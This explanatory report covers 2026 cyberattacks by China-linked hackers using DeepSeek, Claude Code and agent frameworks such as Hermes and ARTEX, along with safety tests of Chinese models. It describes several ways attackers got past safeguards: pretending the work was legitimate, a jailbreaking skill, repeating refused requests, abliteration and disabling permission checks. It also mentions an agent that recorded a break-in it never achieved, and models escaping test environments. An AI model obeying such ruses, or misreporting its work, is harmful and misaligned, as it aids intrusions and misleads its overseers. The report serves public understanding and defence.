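# Chinese hackers' use of DeepSeek and other weakly safeguarded AI models, and the US–China AI talks of September 2026

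## What Bloomberg reported about Chinese hackers and DeepSeek

In late August 2026, Bloomberg News reported that hacking groups tied to the Chinese state had incorporated DeepSeek into their attacks on foreign targets. The Chinese company DeepSeek makes AI models of the same name that anyone can download. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, said state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their number of attacks since they began using AI. Researchers attributed DeepSeek's popularity partly to its low running cost and partly to the fact that it refuses few requests.

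Other outlets ran the syndicated article, including NDTV, as *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, and Deccan Chronicle, on August 25, as *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, lists the story in its database of AI incidents under August 24 as *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI*.

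The findings came from TeamT5 and a second Taiwanese company, CyCraft, not from a government, and Bloomberg did not present them as the view of American intelligence. The following month, the NSA, CISA and FBI, the US agencies for electronic intelligence, cyber defense and federal policing, publicly named DeepSeek in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting the abilities of American models through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. This charge is separate from anything Bloomberg reported.

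The story was published shortly before American and Chinese officials were due to discuss AI in mid-September. Washington wanted those talks to cover cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, as Chen reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks* (2026). In December, The New York Times reported that China-linked hackers using AI had likely breached US agencies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China-linked Hackers Likely Breached US Agencies like FBI and CIA, Using AI* (2026).

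### The two Taiwanese firms

TeamT5 is a threat intelligence firm in Taipei that tracks hacking groups and reports on their methods. ITOCHU, a Japanese trading house that invested in it, said it was founded in 2014 and had about 90 employees, though FINDIT's *TEAM T5 INC*, an entry in a Taiwanese company database, lists 2017 as the founding year. The firm's intelligence product, ThreatVision, is a portal where customers can read reports on hacking groups, monitor the hidden parts of the web and ask the analysts questions. It also sells ThreatSonar, software that searches a customer's computers for intruders. In its product listing with iThome, a Taiwanese technology publisher, TeamT5 claims to track more than 260 adversaries. On the website of Taiwan Excellence, a program that promotes Taiwanese products abroad, it says its clients are government agencies, financial businesses and technology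 companies in the United States and the Asia-Pacific.

Taiwan is a good place to watch Chinese hackers because they attack it so often. Around 35 percent of the attacks TeamT5 saw in 2023 hit Taiwan, and the rest hit countries such as Japan, Korea, India and the United States, according to Vumetric's *Meet TeamT5, the Taiwanese infosec outfit taking on Beijing* (2023), a repost of a profile in The Register. Some 40 percent of TeamT5's clients were outside Taiwan. In September 2021, its staff found that the firm itself had been targeted by a fake news report, which accused it of sending phishing messages to Japan's government and to local technology companies.

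CyCraft, a broader security business, dates its founding to 2017 and counts government agencies, the police and the defense sector among its customers. Its shares have traded in Taiwan since February 2026. Its main product is XCockpit, a subscription service that looks for a client's exposed systems, predicts how an intruder could move from one account to the next, and monitors computers for signs of a break-in. Guan-Iou Li of the Taiwan Stock Exchange writes in *Market Trends* that hundreds of organizations use it, in fields from finance to semiconductors, and that more than 90 percent of customers renew. CyCraft also sells XecGuard, a filter that companies put around their own AI models to catch attempts to make the models break their rules. Its chief executive, Benson Wu, chairs the Taiwan Defense Industry Development Association and advises several government bodies.

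TeamT5 and CyCraft both sell protection against the hackers they describe, and CyCraft also sells AI safeguards, so both may benefit from a story about a popular model with weak safeguards. The evidence behind each finding is therefore worth checking, but the firms' commercial interest is hardly a reason to dismiss the findings, since most of what the public knows about state hacking comes from companies in this position. A month earlier, another firm, Hunt.io, had also described a campaign by Chinese actors that relied on DeepSeek together with an American tool, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026).

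### Models without a landlord

Bloomberg calls DeepSeek's models open-source, the everyday term, but open-weight is more exact. A language model consists mostly of parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers set during training that determine how it responds to a given text. The maker of an open-weight model publishes its weights online, so anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter the model. A fully open-source model would also come with its training data and code, which AI companies seldom release. By contrast, Anthropic's Claude models and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT stay on servers that their makers or partner companies run, and customers reach them over the internet.

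The difference matters because not all safeguards are part of the model. Safeguards, which the press and the researchers Bloomberg spoke to often call guardrails, are measures that stop an AI model from helping with harmful tasks. Some are built into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. Others are provider-side controls, run by the company that hosts the model, which can monitor what customers ask for, block a request, or close an account. The trade publication CybersecAsia reports, for example, that safety measures blocked one hacker's malicious requests to American models and that he eventually lost his account, while DeepSeek, which he reached through open-source software, kept working without hindrance.

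A hacker who runs a downloaded model on his own machines doesn't have to worry about a hosting company. He can also retrain the model to refuse less, and nobody can recall his copy.

It is unclear how far this applies to the groups in Bloomberg's story, because Bloomberg does not specify whether the hackers used DeepSeek's own online service or ran downloaded copies of its models. The researchers' comments about customization and low running costs suggest downloaded copies but don't prove it. If some of the hacking went through DeepSeek's service, the company was in a position to notice it and cut it off.

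An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line, so it can carry out a series of steps by itself. It can run a command, read the result and choose what to try next, while a plain chatbot only returns text for a person to act on. Unit 42, the research arm of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, found one attacker using DeepSeek as the reasoning part of an agent that searched for weaknesses, downloaded attack code and tried it on targets. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is also an agent.

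### What the hackers did with AI

TeamT5 told Bloomberg that in recent months it had obtained scripts (short programs that automate tasks) and logs (records of what a system did) that show hackers affiliated with the Chinese government using DeepSeek throughout their operations. This is better evidence than an analyst's hunch that malicious code looks machine-written, because a log may include the model's name and the requests sent to it. Bloomberg does not say that it examined the material itself.

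Analysts judge the groups to be state-affiliated, meaning that they work for a government or with its support. This judgment, called attribution, is separate from identifying which AI model a group used, so an investigator can be right about one and wrong about the other.

A group known as Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write exploits, which are code that uses a flaw in software to gain access or control. Writing an exploit normally takes a programmer who understands the flaw in some depth, so this case best fits TeamT5's claim that AI now helps with the difficult parts of an attack. It is also the case Bloomberg describes in the least detail, without identifying a victim or a flaw or saying whether the code worked.

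Teleboyi used AI for simpler work. The group had it collect 1,000 IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet) and map the domains that belong to one company. This is reconnaissance, the search for targets and their weak points before an attack. An intruder can use a map of a company's domains to find which of its systems are exposed to the internet, including forgotten servers that may be easier to get into than the main website. Ordinary software has done this for decades, but a model saves the time of the person who would otherwise run the software and sort through the output. This is presumably what TeamT5 meant by hackers delegating mundane tasks.

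A third group, Huapi, used a Chinese model to target the email system of a Taiwanese company. The researchers said only that this model was "likely" DeepSeek.

The remaining cases involve American AI, and Bloomberg describes them in more detail. According to TeamT5, Slime22 had already broken into a Taiwanese technology company when it started using Claude Code. The group set up its own copy of Kali, a well-known collection of tools for penetration testing, in which companies pay specialists to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. It then had Claude use those tools for lateral movement, which means going from the first compromised machine to others on the same network. Anthropic's safeguards should have prevented this, but the hackers got past them by pretending the work was legitimate.

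CyCraft researchers found a shared drive, open to the public, that held thousands of screenshots in Chinese, some as recent as February 2026. The screenshots showed the daily work of a startup with about ten employees that developed hacking tools and sold them for 300,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $44,500 to $74,000). Its customers included at least four separate hacking groups, each with its own campaigns.

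Besides selling, the startup carried out attacks itself. During an attack on a Western think tank, its hackers copied an employee's database for Signal, an encrypted messaging app, from a compromised computer. They consulted ChatGPT for help building a software module to decrypt it. Bloomberg's journalists reviewed screenshots of this, and it is the only episode in the article for which they describe checking the material themselves. They do not report whether the module worked.

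The startup is linked to the Chinese state through one of its four customers. Activity connected to that customer overlaps with operations that others have publicly attributed to Mustang Panda, a group that the US Justice Department says the Chinese government backs. The overlap doesn't establish that the two are the same group, because groups that buy tools from the same vendor can look alike. The finding also suggests how AI might spread among hacking groups. If a chatbot helps a ten-person supplier work faster, all of its customers benefit, including any that never use an AI model themselves.

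In Bloomberg's account, two of the five cases, Grimfengxi's and Teleboyi's, involved DeepSeek, and a third probably did. The other two involved companies whose safeguards the same researchers consider much stricter. That had happened before. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-backed hackers had tricked Claude Code into attempting to infiltrate 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention. Anthropic could see the activity because it runs the service the hackers used. Nobody can monitor a downloaded model that way, so investigators depend on what hackers leave exposed, such as an unprotected drive or a server with the logs still on it, and they will miss careful groups.

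### Why DeepSeek, and how sure the researchers were

Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, told Bloomberg that Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails." Li said Western models are also in great demand, but their safeguards "require a lot more effort to bypass." Some hackers do make that effort, as in the Slime22 case.

The researchers attributed hackers' use of DeepSeek to its performance, ease of customization and low running cost, as well as its weak safeguards. They had not yet recorded any incidents involving Kimi K3, a more powerful model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, and believed it was too expensive for hackers to run. If cost is keeping hackers away from a stronger model, it may also explain much of DeepSeek's appeal, and Li's emphasis on safeguards would need some qualification.

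The researchers may have missed some use of Kimi K3, since they admitted that they could not always identify which model a group had used. Finished code carries no reliable mark of the model that wrote it, so unless investigators obtain logs or settings that name the model, they may be able to say only that some AI was involved. For example, Trend Micro, a large Japanese security company, reports in its *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) that Earth Krahang, a China-aligned group, improved a publicly available exploit using AI, but it describes the tool only as generative AI. The claim that DeepSeek is the favorite therefore rests on the cases where the model left a trace and on the general impression of people who track these groups professionally, which has some value but isn't a count.

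The claim that attacks more than doubled is even less precise, since Bloomberg gives neither a starting figure nor a period. TeamT5 dated the increase from when the groups began using any AI model, though many readers tied it more closely to DeepSeek. Within a day, Perez Izquierdo wrote in *DeepSeek y los hackers de Xi Jinping* (2026), published by the Argentine outlet Infobae, that the groups had doubled the frequency and scale of their operations since adopting DeepSeek in particular. The article also described the model's security controls as practically nonexistent, whereas Bloomberg had called them "relatively lax."

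Even in its milder form, Bloomberg's report described hackers getting results from systems far less capable than the advanced American models that most worried national security officials in Washington at the time. Several of those American models had broken out of their test environments. The researchers stressed that the hackers were experienced and used AI to do more of what they already knew how to do.

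OpenAI responded to Bloomberg with a general statement that it is committed to identifying, preventing and disrupting abuse of its models. Anthropic, which has barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services, did not answer Bloomberg's questions. China's embassy in Washington, its foreign ministry and DeepSeek did not respond. DeepSeek was the only company that could have said whether any of the hackers had been using its own servers.

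## What recovered logs show AI doing in the attacks

At least one hacker is known to have used DeepSeek through the company's own online service, which means the AI ran on DeepSeek's servers. He is the hacker mentioned earlier who carried on with DeepSeek after losing an account with an American provider. Unit 42 described him as a Chinese-speaking operator in Zhuhai, in southern China, in a report published on July 30, 2026, nearly four weeks before Bloomberg's story. Unit 42 recovered his agent's logs and published them in much more detail than Bloomberg gave about the logs TeamT5 had obtained.

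He probably didn't work for the state. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reports that Unit 42's researchers believe he was independent, and Unit 42's own report describes him as an opportunist. His case is good evidence of what DeepSeek can do for a hacker, but it only weakly indicates how Chinese state groups use it.

### How the agent exposed its own files

The operator ran DeepSeek inside Hermes Agent, an open-source program that the AI company Nous Research released in February 2026. Hermes gives a model a command line, a memory that lasts between sessions, and a set of written procedures called skills. The operator sent instructions through the messaging app Telegram.

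One of those orders led the agent to start a file server, a program that lets others download files from a folder over the internet. The agent shared the operator's entire home directory rather than a separate folder, exposing his attack scripts, target lists, access keys, command history and AI tool settings, along with Hermes's logs of its own work. Unit 42 considers this an accident because the operator was cautious elsewhere. He emptied his exploit folders after use and had set Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, not to save conversations.

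Unit 42 has detailed logs of DeepSeek's work but no Codex conversations. The operator had deleted the list of targets for one batch of attacks, so nobody can say how many systems he tried to break into.

### The session of May 7

The most useful log covers a session on May 7, 2026, which began with a single instruction from the operator. Unit 42 recovered no further input from him, though he may have given some.

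The agent started with Langflow, a program for building AI applications that had a serious known flaw. It downloaded a published exploit and looked for targets on FOFA, a Chinese search engine for internet-connected systems. FOFA listed 84 installations. One ran a vulnerable version, but the exploit could not work with its configuration. The agent noted that there were few installations, put the number it could exploit at "probably 0," and decided to look for a flaw that affected more systems.

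As far as the log shows, the agent chose its next steps itself. It counted the installations of ten families of software. It then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for exploits of flaws cataloged in 2026, and sorted them by how many stars users had given them. It compared the candidates by severity, by how widely people used the software, and by how easy the flaw looked to exploit. It settled on a flaw in n8n, a program for automating routine office work, and called this option "extremely promising." The flaw had the maximum severity score of 10, and the exploit had 258 stars, which the agent took as a sign that hackers were already using it widely.

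FOFA listed 647,017 n8n systems worldwide, 25,209 of them in China. The agent sampled about 100 systems, all of them in China, and probed about 40 of those to find out which version of n8n they ran. Most were unreachable or didn't respond, but three ran vulnerable versions. The agent tried to exploit those three and failed to breach any of them.

One of the three systems had web forms that might have let the attack in, but they all required a login. The agent went back to the exploit code only after finding this, and saw that the exploit needed a form open to anyone. It then scanned more than 50 other Chinese systems for such a form and found none, which is where the recovered log ends.

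The reason it looked for victims in China is unclear. Andy Piazza, Unit 42's senior director of threat intelligence, said in comments published by Cybersecurity Dive that the targeting could have been intentional or "simply a random list."

The agent gave up on a dead end, compared the alternatives and started again. Ordinary scanners have never done this part of a hacker's work; they run a fixed set of checks and stop. The agent's judgment was less impressive. Twice it set out to use an exploit before checking what the exploit required, and it considered GitHub stars, which at best measure how many programmers found some code interesting.

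Unit 42 writes that the agent did "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes." This seems like an overestimate for about 40 probed systems. A competent person with a script could check the versions of 40 servers in minutes. Comparing ten families of software would take longer, but probably only a day or two.

### What the failures can rule out

The agent's 50 failed attempts in this session don't rule out a low success rate. If every system has the same chance *p* of falling to the attack and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all 50 attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^50. An attacker with a success rate of 1 percent would therefore fail all 50 times in about 60 percent of such sessions.

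If *p* is 6 percent, the chance of 50 straight failures drops to about 4.5 percent. Statisticians commonly stop attributing a result to bad luck when its probability falls below about 5 percent, so 50 failures are compatible with any success rate up to about 6 percent. (In general, after *n* failures and no successes, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by *n*.) Even a low success rate may be useful to a hacker who can automate the work. Against the 25,209 systems in China, a 1 percent rate would mean about 250 break-ins, and a 6 percent rate about 1,500.

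This calculation assumes a random sample, but the agent took its targets from search results. Systems that turn up together may resemble one another, for example because the same company hosts them, so the true rate could be above 6 percent. The 50-odd attempts were also scans for an open form, not complete attacks. They show how rarely the agent found the one setup this exploit needs, and another flaw might have given a very different result.

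Unit 42 calls the margin of failure narrow because only the targets' settings stopped the agent, and systems with weaker settings would have been susceptible. That is true of any individual system with such settings, but the session doesn't show how many there are.

### What the operator did by hand

The operator also attacked systems himself, using FOFA and his own scripts, and did gain access this way. Unit 42 found more than 460 targets across his attempts and the agent's combined.

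| Software attacked | Who ran the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Agent | No breach |
| n8n | Agent | No breach |
| Citrix NetScaler, which handles remote logins | Operator | Data stolen from three organizations |
| Marimo, a notebook for programmers | Operator | Commands run on 11 systems |
| Apache Tomcat, a web server | Operator | Attempts on nine servers, success unconfirmed |
| A Windows VPN component | Operator | Attempts on three systems, success unconfirmed |

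The Citrix flaw let him read parts of a device's memory. He searched them for login cookies, which show that a user has already signed in, presumably so that he could take over the session without a password. He targeted a government body in Malaysia over several days, refining the attack and hiding his IP address on later visits. Unit 42 considers this more deliberate than the agent's indiscriminate scanning of Chinese systems.

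AI may well have helped the operator prepare the attacks that worked, although he carried them out by hand rather than through the agent. He had given Codex full access to the folders where he developed exploits, and Unit 42 finds the overlap between those folders and his successful campaigns "notable." Without the chat logs, it can't tell whether Codex wrote any of the code. He also maintained a news feed that gathered announcements of software flaws from 17 sources and used DeepSeek to pick out the exploitable ones.

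Some accounts of the case credit the agent with the operator's successes. In the OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), a summary labeled as AI-generated attributes the data theft to "AI-driven attacks." Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* opens by saying that the operator used language models to compromise systems in Asia. It then includes the flaws behind the manual break-ins in its list of those the agent turned to, although the list marks them as manual.

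Unit 42's summary makes it easy to overstate the agent's role. It says the agent's research led it to all seven vulnerabilities in the campaign, but the detailed table further down attributes only the Langflow and n8n attempts to the agent. Cybersecurity Dive distinguished the agent's work from the rest.

### The models he tried

The operator had tested several other models. He set up the programming tools Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and used Qwen Code with the Chinese models Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax. Unit 42 thinks he was comparing the available options. He used Qwen Code in only two sessions. His Claude Code history has ten entries, nearly all of them to check whether the connection worked or which model was answering. He sent his traffic to the two American tools through an intermediary, which made it harder to trace, but contacted DeepSeek and Qwen directly.

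OpenAI told Unit 42 that its controls had blocked requests that broke its rules. The operator kept trying. By the time Unit 42 shared its findings with OpenAI, the company's systems had already flagged and disabled an account that it believes was linked to the campaign.

There is no similar evidence that Claude refused the operator's requests. The OECD summary says "Western AI platforms" refused them, but only OpenAI confirmed refusals, and the ten recovered Claude Code entries include no request for an attack.

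Unit 42 concludes that American controls "likely" led him to choose the most permissive model. It is hard to say how permissive DeepSeek was by itself, because Hermes came with a skill for jailbreaking, or getting a model to do what it would otherwise refuse. Unit 42 lists the skill as available but doesn't say whether he needed it.

DeepSeek could have closed his account too, since the attack requests passed through its service, but Unit 42 does not report that it did. The campaign did not depend on DeepSeek's models being downloadable, because a company that kept its weights private but ran its service the same way would have been just as useful to him.

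### Claude Code and DeepSeek on 13 Hong Kong servers

Hunt.io, which searches the internet for hackers' servers, also found its cases through folders that hackers left open. In June 2026, while tracking a known piece of malware, it found a group of 13 servers in Hong Kong. One had an open folder with 2,431 files and attack notes in simplified Chinese. The firm published the case in July as *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026).

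These operators had more success than the agent in Zhuhai. In Thailand they copied a government database of employees' names, positions and national ID numbers. In Afghanistan they took the source code and database passwords of an application citizens use to send complaints to the government. Hunt.io points out that a foreign intelligence service could use such access to watch for unrest.

They also broke into a chemical company and a telecom manufacturer in Taiwan. Hunt.io's key findings mention Taiwanese government systems, but the two Taiwanese victims it describes are both companies. The operators extracted the details of four administrator accounts from a large payment processor.

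The operators did less harm to most of their targets. They used a scoring script to help scan more than 5,890 government systems in ten countries. They scouted eight other Taiwanese companies, including shipping lines and drone makers, but did not attack them. Two NASA systems appear in the scanning logs, with no sign that anyone followed up. The operators had also started to copy the websites of the D.C. Council and of Delaware County, Pennsylvania, for phishing, but Hunt.io found no code in the copies for capturing passwords.

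Hundreds of files of model output show how the operators used AI. Claude Code ran the commands, kept sessions going and handled several tasks in parallel. DeepSeek's V4 Pro model worked out the attack logic and wrote scripts. A file of standing instructions directed Claude Code to create the phishing pages, test them and keep improving them.

Hunt.io calls this a split between two models, which may be misleading. Claude Code normally uses Anthropic's Claude models, but users can connect it to others. Hunt.io describes DeepSeek as the "underlying reasoning model," so Claude may have done little or none of the reasoning. If so, Anthropic's safeguards had few chances to stop anything, because the important requests went to DeepSeek. The hackers would then have used American software with a Chinese model rather than tricked an American model.

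AI helped with these break-ins, but it is uncertain which steps it carried out by itself, because Hunt.io published no log like the one that let Unit 42 follow its agent from one decision to the next. People also seem to have been involved, so it would go too far to say that AI carried out the break-ins. Someone typed test entries into the Thai database, and the inconsistent file names suggested to Hunt.io that several operators had worked independently, rather than that an automated process had sorted the material. Hunt.io considers the campaign consistent with hackers based in China but doesn't name a group.

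### An agent left running in Thailand's finance ministry

A second Hunt.io case, also from July, comes closer to an AI working alone. Hunt.io investigated it with the security researcher and journalist Bob Diachenko and published the findings as *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026). Between July 9 and 13, they found 585 files in three open folders on a Hong Kong server. The operator had been running Hermes, the same program as in the Zhuhai case, in a mode that runs risky commands without asking for human approval.

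Five log files record what the agent did. The agent twice ran a standard, publicly available program to look for ways to gain higher privileges on a computer. It also listed services and files. In one log, it produced more output than the server could process. It also searched a web folder that belonged to the office of the ministry's permanent secretary and held performance reviews and personnel records going back to 2012.

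All of this took place on machines the hackers could already use. How they first got in is unknown, and there is no evidence that the agent was involved. Hunt.io also found no evidence that the files left the ministry.

The five logs support the claim that the agent did much of the exploring inside the network, but not Hunt.io's broader claim that it largely drove the operation. The folders also held scripts written for particular ministry systems, a list of likely passwords based on the ministry's department names, and new malware called Hades. A person could have made all of these without the agent, or with another AI tool.

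Some of the apparent successes are uncertain too. The hackers had saved session cookies from one of the ministry's administration panels, but the panel's software sets them for every visitor, so they don't prove that anyone logged in.

The case has only an indirect connection to DeepSeek, because Hunt.io doesn't name the model that ran inside Hermes. Hunt.io has low to medium confidence that the operator speaks Chinese or knows the language well, and it names no group. The finance ministry has not publicly acknowledged a breach and did not answer The Record's questions for its article *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*. Thailand's national response team confirmed that it had received Hunt.io's warning. Soon after the findings came out, Thai officials announced stronger defenses against attacks by AI agents, without mentioning the ministry.

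### Later and larger campaigns

An agent that works without supervision can also build on its own mistakes. This happened in a third Hunt.io case, described in *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), published on September 3. The operator used a system called SecFlow, which divided each attack among several AI workers that shared their notes. SecFlow could switch the workers between Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek.

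One worker recorded a successful break-in without evidence, and the other workers adopted the claim. Although more than 27 follow-up tests failed, the system kept assigning workers to install tools on a machine it had apparently never entered.

Other attacks in the same campaign succeeded. In the most extensive one, the intruders copied 822 account records and some patient information from the government of Fengtai, a district of Beijing. Hunt.io credits the AI with organizing the work and making the campaign faster and broader. The break-ins still relied on published exploits, stolen passwords and conventional scripts.

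By the fall, agents were getting into systems much more often than the Zhuhai session suggests. In October, the security firm VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* described a server from which one operator had sent AI agents against 66 organizations in three weeks. It reported that 48 of these operations gained some access, and 45 got at least as far as running commands on a victim's system.

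The 73 percent success rate isn't directly comparable with the Zhuhai result. VULONE counted whole operations, which could each include many attempts by different methods, while the Zhuhai agent tried one exploit briefly on each of many systems. The targets included Vietnam's defense ministry and Taiwan's legislature, but VULONE found no sign of state sponsorship and thinks the operator was after money.

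A case later that month did involve a state group. *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), by the large American security company CrowdStrike, describes a Chinese group using DeepSeek and another commercial model inside ARTEX, an open-source framework that coordinates many agents. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) recounts that CrowdStrike could read the agents' transcripts because the group's control server intermittently exposed them. The activity began on October 17, and within 11 days CrowdStrike had seen attacks from that one server on organizations in at least 14 countries.

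The group targeted more than 200 organizations, and CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine of them, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). The nine include two Latin American foreign ministries, where CrowdStrike reports extensive intrusions. The headline of Kapko's CyberScoop article, *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026), gives a higher count of 140 compromised targets, which may include looser forms of access. Bot Mutiny notes that no government or victim has confirmed the findings.

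This campaign supplies what the earlier evidence most lacked, a single case with agent transcripts, a state-affiliated group and confirmed break-ins. The Zhuhai logs showed DeepSeek directing an agent, but for an independent hacker who had no success with it.

A human operator supervised several attacks at once and stepped in to steer the agents. Planning agents divided the work, and other agents carried it out. In one intrusion described by The Hacker News, the operator supplied authentication keys that the victim hadn't changed since 2022, and the agent used them to get into the victim's mailboxes. In another intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), more than any human team could read during a break-in.

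## The case that weak safeguards draw hackers to DeepSeek

The state group behind the ARTEX campaign and the independent hacker in Zhuhai had little in common, but both ran their agents on DeepSeek. The most common explanation is that DeepSeek refuses requests less often than American models do. Charles Li pointed to its "very low cyber guardrails", and Unit 42 similarly concluded from the Zhuhai case that "threat actors follow the path of least resistance."

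Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 12 that Chinese models "are dangerous because they don't have guardrails." Bloomberg first reported the remark, and Yin's *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, repeated it. On November 20, two Republican House committee chairs, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, announced in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). They warned that anyone can strip the safeguards from the most dangerous of these models for "a few thousand dollars in compute."

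The argument is most convincing for agents. A person can reword a question that a chatbot refuses, but an agent may work through hundreds of steps with nobody there to reword a refused request. If a model has a 1 percent chance of refusing each step of an attack, independently of the others, its chance of completing 300 steps without a refusal is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. A hacker who wants to leave an agent unattended might therefore accept a somewhat weaker model that never refuses.

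This changes if the agent can repeat a refused request. If each repeat has the same 99 percent chance of getting through, refusals add only about three requests to a run of 300. Repeating requests is risky when the company running the model keeps count of them, which is how OpenAI came to flag the account linked to the Zhuhai operator.

### Where a safeguard can act

Li, Bessent and the House chairs all talk about safeguards in general, but a safeguard's effectiveness depends partly on where it is applied. A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals, but users can easily undo them. One method, abliteration, compares the model's internal activity on requests it refuses and requests it answers, then edits the weights to suppress the difference. The model loses most of its tendency to refuse but keeps most of its other abilities.

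Besides monitoring use and banning accounts, providers can use classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that such measures require control over access to the model.

Finally, the program that connects a model to a computer may ask the user for permission before running a command. These checks mostly protect users from the model's mistakes. They do little to stop a hacker, who can turn them off.

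| Safeguard | Who controls it | On DeepSeek's own service | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The developer, until someone alters the weights | Probably much the same as in a downloaded copy | Weak in AISI's tests, and removable |
| Provider-side controls | The company hosting the model | Possible, but Unit 42 reports no action by DeepSeek in the Zhuhai case | None if the hacker hosts the model himself |
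| Permission checks | The user | Depend on the program, and the user can turn them off | The same |

Unit 42 describes DeepSeek as having "minimal safety controls" and adds that the operator reached it through Hermes, a program with no restrictions on the user's side. But a different company makes Hermes, and its lack of restrictions can't explain why he preferred DeepSeek, because he had removed the permission checks from all four of his AI tools, including Claude Code and Codex. The American models differed in his case because their providers had control over them.

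Li's phrase could refer to DeepSeek's training, its service or both. The House chairs clearly mean trained refusals, since those are the safeguards that a few thousand dollars of computing can remove.

### What DeepSeek was in a position to see

Because the Zhuhai operator used DeepSeek's own service, the agent's reasoning ran on the company's servers as the agent picked targets, studied the exploit code and decided what to try next. DeepSeek could still screen those requests after publishing the weights, so open weights don't explain this case.

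DeepSeek may not have been looking, or it may have looked and missed him, since an agent's requests can resemble those of a legitimate security tester.

The operator used an intermediary only for the American tools, which would make sense if he expected DeepSeek not to interfere. But people in China often need an intermediary just to reach American AI services.

Stricter controls at DeepSeek would have made things harder for him, but he could have switched to another company that hosts DeepSeek's models or rented the hardware to run a copy himself. US government testers ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, the company's large model from this spring, on Nvidia's H200 and B200 data-center chips, which few lone hackers own. A state-affiliated group would find it much easier to stop relying on DeepSeek's own service.

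### How often the models refuse

Those testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in security and performance, and warned that these shortcomings could endanger developers, consumers and national security. The finding helped give DeepSeek its reputation for weak safeguards, but CAISI had tested older models than the ones hackers used in 2026.

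CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro measured what the model could do and what it cost, but didn't cover refusals. CAISI estimated that the model was about eight months behind the best American models.

The best public evidence on V4 Pro's refusals comes from tests that AISI published in July. AISI gave the model 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from problems for people with some technical background to problems for experts with ten years' experience. V4 Pro "occasionally refused," mostly when the task was reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. The testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. AISI gives no exact refusal rate, but the result supports Li on the model's training. An agent can repeat a request as often as necessary, so such refusals will hardly stop it.

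Tests of other Chinese models show how much the wording of a request matters. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model from Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu. CAISI first sent the model 30 requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorized purpose, such as sabotage or getting past security software, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 published jailbreaks and used the most effective one, but the model still refused most of the requests. The jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed.

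CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, a test developed at Carnegie Mellon University. Each task provides a vulnerable version of the software that Chrome uses to run web pages' code, along with the patch that fixes the flaw. The model has up to 300 turns to build the most powerful exploit it can. GLM-5.2 never refused during the ten tasks.

The two results are compatible because only the first set of requests stated bad intentions. Security professionals also write exploits to find out how serious a flaw is, so the task alone doesn't show that a user is a hacker. GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to react to stated malice, which a competent hacker can leave out. American models have the same weakness to some degree, as the Slime22 case showed.

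CAISI considered GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, which is weak evidence that DeepSeek's model is easier to jailbreak than GLM-5.2. But CAISI and AISI both ran DeepSeek's model outside the company's own service, and CAISI warns that tests through the developers' services might produce different results. Neither institute's results can therefore establish how much DeepSeek blocks on its own servers, which is what mattered in Zhuhai.

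### Stronger models with equally weak safeguards

In July the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack a simulated network.

Kimi K3 was limited by its ability. It scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, but it did not achieve the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models did so in an average of 20 tasks. In a simulated company network that takes a human expert about 20 hours to attack, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize setting off alarms.

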